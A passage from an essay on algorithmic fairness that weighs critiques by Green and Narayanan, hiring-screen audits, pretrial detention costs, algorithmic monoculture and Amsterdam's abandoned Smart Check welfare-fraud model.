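For pretrial detention, Green answers yes to both questions. He suggests that courts detain fewer people and offer support to those at high risk. He reports that reoffending did not increase in several places that have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Algorithms could help to direct this support or to clear old criminal records, neither of which requires giving judges a score for deciding whom to jail.

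For our lender, a relational reform might bring group A's default rate down from 50% to group B's 30%, so that calibration and equal error rates would no longer have to conflict. A structural reform might make a refusal less serious, perhaps by giving people who can't get a mortgage another way to find a decent home. Either could help more than moving a threshold. But until the default rates are equal, the lender still has to refuse somebody, and the impossibility theorems still apply. Green's approach mostly makes the theorems matter less, though he calls it an escape from them. It also depends more on governments than on lenders, because lenders can't improve the schools.

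### Does the tool work at all?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) makes a similar case in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* and says the work disillusioned him. He now thinks the campaign for fair algorithms has done little to prevent harm, largely because unequal results are often a symptom of a worse problem.

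Hiring is Narayanan's main example. Some companies sell software that scores applicants on recorded video interviews, or on games such as one where they decide how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. The sellers advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no seller that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, it gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

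A bias audit can miss this kind of fault. Suppose a tool picks applicants by tossing a coin. It selects about half of every group, so it passes the four-fifths rule. It also satisfies equalized odds, and its maker could truthfully advertise both results. Narayanan calls fairness work in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software covers up a hiring process that doesn't work and the audit hides the software's faults. He also thinks these tools demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. Employers use them mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, which an audit that compares applicants for one job won't reveal.

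Audits can also miss the disparities they are meant to find. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened using games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had checked only totals like these, but American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11% of the 772 positions with enough data. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

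Auditors could correct that mistake by checking each job, but they would need a different kind of study to find out whether the games measure anything useful. Employers already have to show this in a disparate impact case, but only after someone has found a disparity.

### Who should decide how much to correct?

Even when a tool works, people may disagree about how much inequality its users should correct. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers this unjust but doubts that any formula can determine how small the gap should be, or how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should repair. He thinks democratic politics should settle these questions. In his view, fairness researchers who settle them by choosing a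 measure are making political choices in technical language and will meet resistance when the public notices.

He is right that a measure can hide a choice about redistribution. But public acceptance does not make a policy fair, because a majority may be content with one that is unfair to a minority. Political debate also requires information. People could argue about Amazon's delivery map only because reporters had measured the gap.

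Narayanan proposes instead to study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, meaning the model together with the officials who use it and the rules they follow. He cites Megan Stevenson, who found that in Kentucky, judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. If this is right, changing the scores would have done little to narrow the racial gap in release rates, because it came mainly from where defendants lived.

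He also wants agencies to ask whether a model is worth its price. Suppose a programme has $1 million, each place costs $1,000, and 40% of applicants are in serious need. If it chooses at random, it can serve 1,000 people, including 400 in serious need. If it spends $200,000 on a model that raises the share of places going to people in serious need to 48%, it can serve only 800, including 384 in serious need. The programme would do more good by spending the money on places, but an agency would not discover this by comparing two fairness measures for the model.

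### Complaints that aren't about groups

Narayanan asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Broward County would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on statistics about other people. Some legal scholars object that this fails to respect defendants as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Making the scores more accurate doesn't resolve this objection. The objection is stronger against a court than against a bank, because the state needs a better reason to jail someone than a lender needs to refuse a loan.

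Others accept detention in principle but ask how dangerous a person must be to justify it. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people whether they would rather spend various lengths of time in jail or be the victim of various crimes. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, the project grew out of the question of whether you would prefer a day in jail or a burglary. We can use the answers to compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime.

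Suppose people consider 30 days in jail as bad as being robbed. Jailing ten defendants for 30 days then prevents as much harm as it causes only if it prevents ten robberies, so each defendant would have to be almost certain to rob someone that month. COMPAS's predictions are far less certain than that, since only about half of the defendants it flagged reoffended in any way within two years.

Stevenson and Mayson conclude that even short stays in jail do grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who warrant detention. Their method asks people to make imaginary choices, which they may judge badly, and it leaves out the effects of crime on neighbours and of jail on families. But their result would have to be far off for a medium COMPAS score to justify jailing someone. If it is even roughly right, ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about how to distribute the mistakes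 made in a practice that is seldom justified.

### Refused by everyone

A person can also suffer because many decision-makers use the same model. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this systemic exclusion. They don't think one employer's arbitrary rule necessarily wrongs anybody, since applicants can try elsewhere, but it becomes a problem when every employer adopts it. This can happen even if the rule satisfies the usual fairness measures.

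Suppose three lenders serve group A, and all of them use our lender's scores. They refuse the same 300 good borrowers, who then can't get a loan from anyone. If each lender instead had its own model, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, only about 108 good borrowers would be refused by all three. But the number of defaulters who could get a loan from at least one lender would rise from 50 to about 135.

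Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that jobs are different. If there are three candidates and two vacancies, one person goes without work however many algorithms the firms use. If the firms share an algorithm, the second-ranked candidate still gets a job, because the second firm hires her once the first has hired the top-ranked candidate. If we know nothing about how the algorithms rank people, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the numbers would change if firms hired everyone above a fixed score. Lenders approve applicants in roughly that way, so the reply is much weaker for loans.

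There is some evidence that shared screening makes rejections overlap. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. In their simulations, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poorly suited to all the jobs. But most of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so a single poor performance could affect many applications.

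Language models may have a similar effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that used them to rank applicants, and the share of applicants who got no interviews was highest when every firm used the same model. That share was considerably lower when firms used different models from the same company. However, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) warns that models can share biases because they learn from much of the same public text. Human employers, by contrast, vary widely in how much they discriminate, so an applicant who meets a prejudiced one may do better with the next.

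Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, think the number of people excluded is only part of the problem. They borrow an example of a society where warriors get all the wealth and respect, and a single contest at age 16 decides who becomes a warrior. Even if every child had the same training, someone with a gift for writing would have no way to succeed. They therefore want more kinds of opportunity and more ways to qualify for each. Their proposal resembles Green's structural response, and both draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin.

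### No way to object

Many people who complain about an automated decision just want to know the reason for it and have somebody correct a mistake. Narayanan thinks explanations and appeals matter more in such cases than equal error rates do. Our lender could have corrected its mistakes without calculating any fairness measures if it had let the 200 safe applicants from Eastside appeal and show their credit histories.

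Appeals don't help people who never hear about them or don't have time to use them. They are also expensive because they require staff, and Narayanan says companies and agencies resist them for this reason, since many bought the software to save on staff. He has also seen sellers promise full automation and then, after something goes wrong, point to small print saying that a human must make the final decision.

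A human can sometimes notice factors that a model wasn't designed to include. For example, judges often override high risk scores for young defendants because they consider young people less to blame.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known case of what can happen without effective appeals. In 2019, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among families receiving childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

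The discrimination was only part of the wrong. If officials had also falsely accused more families without a migration background, the figures would have looked more equal, but the scandal would have been worse. *Fair decision making in justice with AI*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, blames the tax authority's blind adherence to strict rules. A better-balanced algorithm would not have changed those rules.

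### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding a higher proportion of applications with serious errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later investigated the project, and the city gave them the model's code and summaries of its results.

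Smart Check scored each applicant using 15 facts, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It did not use sex, age, nationality or postcode. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted privacy officials, the firm Deloitte and a council of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates.

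This council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the whole experiment. It said the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and payments may be late in the meantime. The city went ahead with the experiment despite the council's objection.

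The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
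| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged people who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, which group does worse depends on the row. Non-Dutch applicants do worse in the first three rows, but flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure differs from the false positive rate because it divides by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. For our lender, it would be 30% in group A and 10% in group B.

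The city then tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers, and found that they made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

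To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But other gaps grew. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be flagged by mistake, and that difference widened, as the last row of the table shows. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction might still leave migrant women, or those in particular neighbourhoods, worse off.

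In the summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. With so few applications, some of the reversal may have been chance.

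The manager of Smart Check wanted another year, but in November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, saying he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. By then Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

This is good evidence that passing a fairness test before launch doesn't guarantee a fair result afterwards. It is weaker evidence that nobody can build a fair welfare model, because this one also failed at its basic job, which was reason enough for the city to drop it. The welfare recipients mostly complained about other things. According to the Pulitzer Center article, they wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less suspicion from officials. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

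### Why measure fairness anyway?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a former data scientist on the project, points out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Smart Check's bias came to light within months because the city could count the model's mistakes, but the caseworkers' bias might have remained unknown if nobody had needed a comparison.

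In a related defence of shared algorithms, Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when many firms use one ranking than when each has its own. An auditor can rerun a model on the same case with one detail changed, but can't reliably test an official this way, because the official may remember the case or guess the purpose of the test.

Measured disparities have also led to corrections, such as the new target for the hospital algorithm. Narayanan also mentions that Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, and that a British police force changed a risk tool after people complained that it singled out poor neighbourhoods. He credits fairness campaigners with much of the pressure for such changes, although he thinks these successes are rare.

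Critics sometimes worry that small repairs make deeper reform less likely. Narayanan considers this hard to test. The worry would also be a poor reason to leave a known fault in place, because a patient overlooked by a hospital this year can't wait for a fairer health system. It is more serious when a repair makes an indefensible practice look respectable, as a bias audit might do for a hiring game that measures nothing.

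In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) accept that researchers must pay attention to society but still want better fairness measures. Small, undetected biases can grow as people and AI systems influence one another. Most existing measures also handle only one trait at a time, so they would miss the migrant women de Zwart worried about.

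The textbook that Narayanan helped to write treats fairness measures as diagnostics for detecting possible discrimination, never as constraints for a model to satisfy. Amsterdam's experience supports this view, since the city met its fairness target in testing but missed it in use, and officials then used the same measure to detect the problem. But ruling out constraints entirely is too strong, because equal false negative rates were a reasonable target for the Kansas mental health programme. Achieving them required almost no sacrifice, and the people the list missed had a claim to help.
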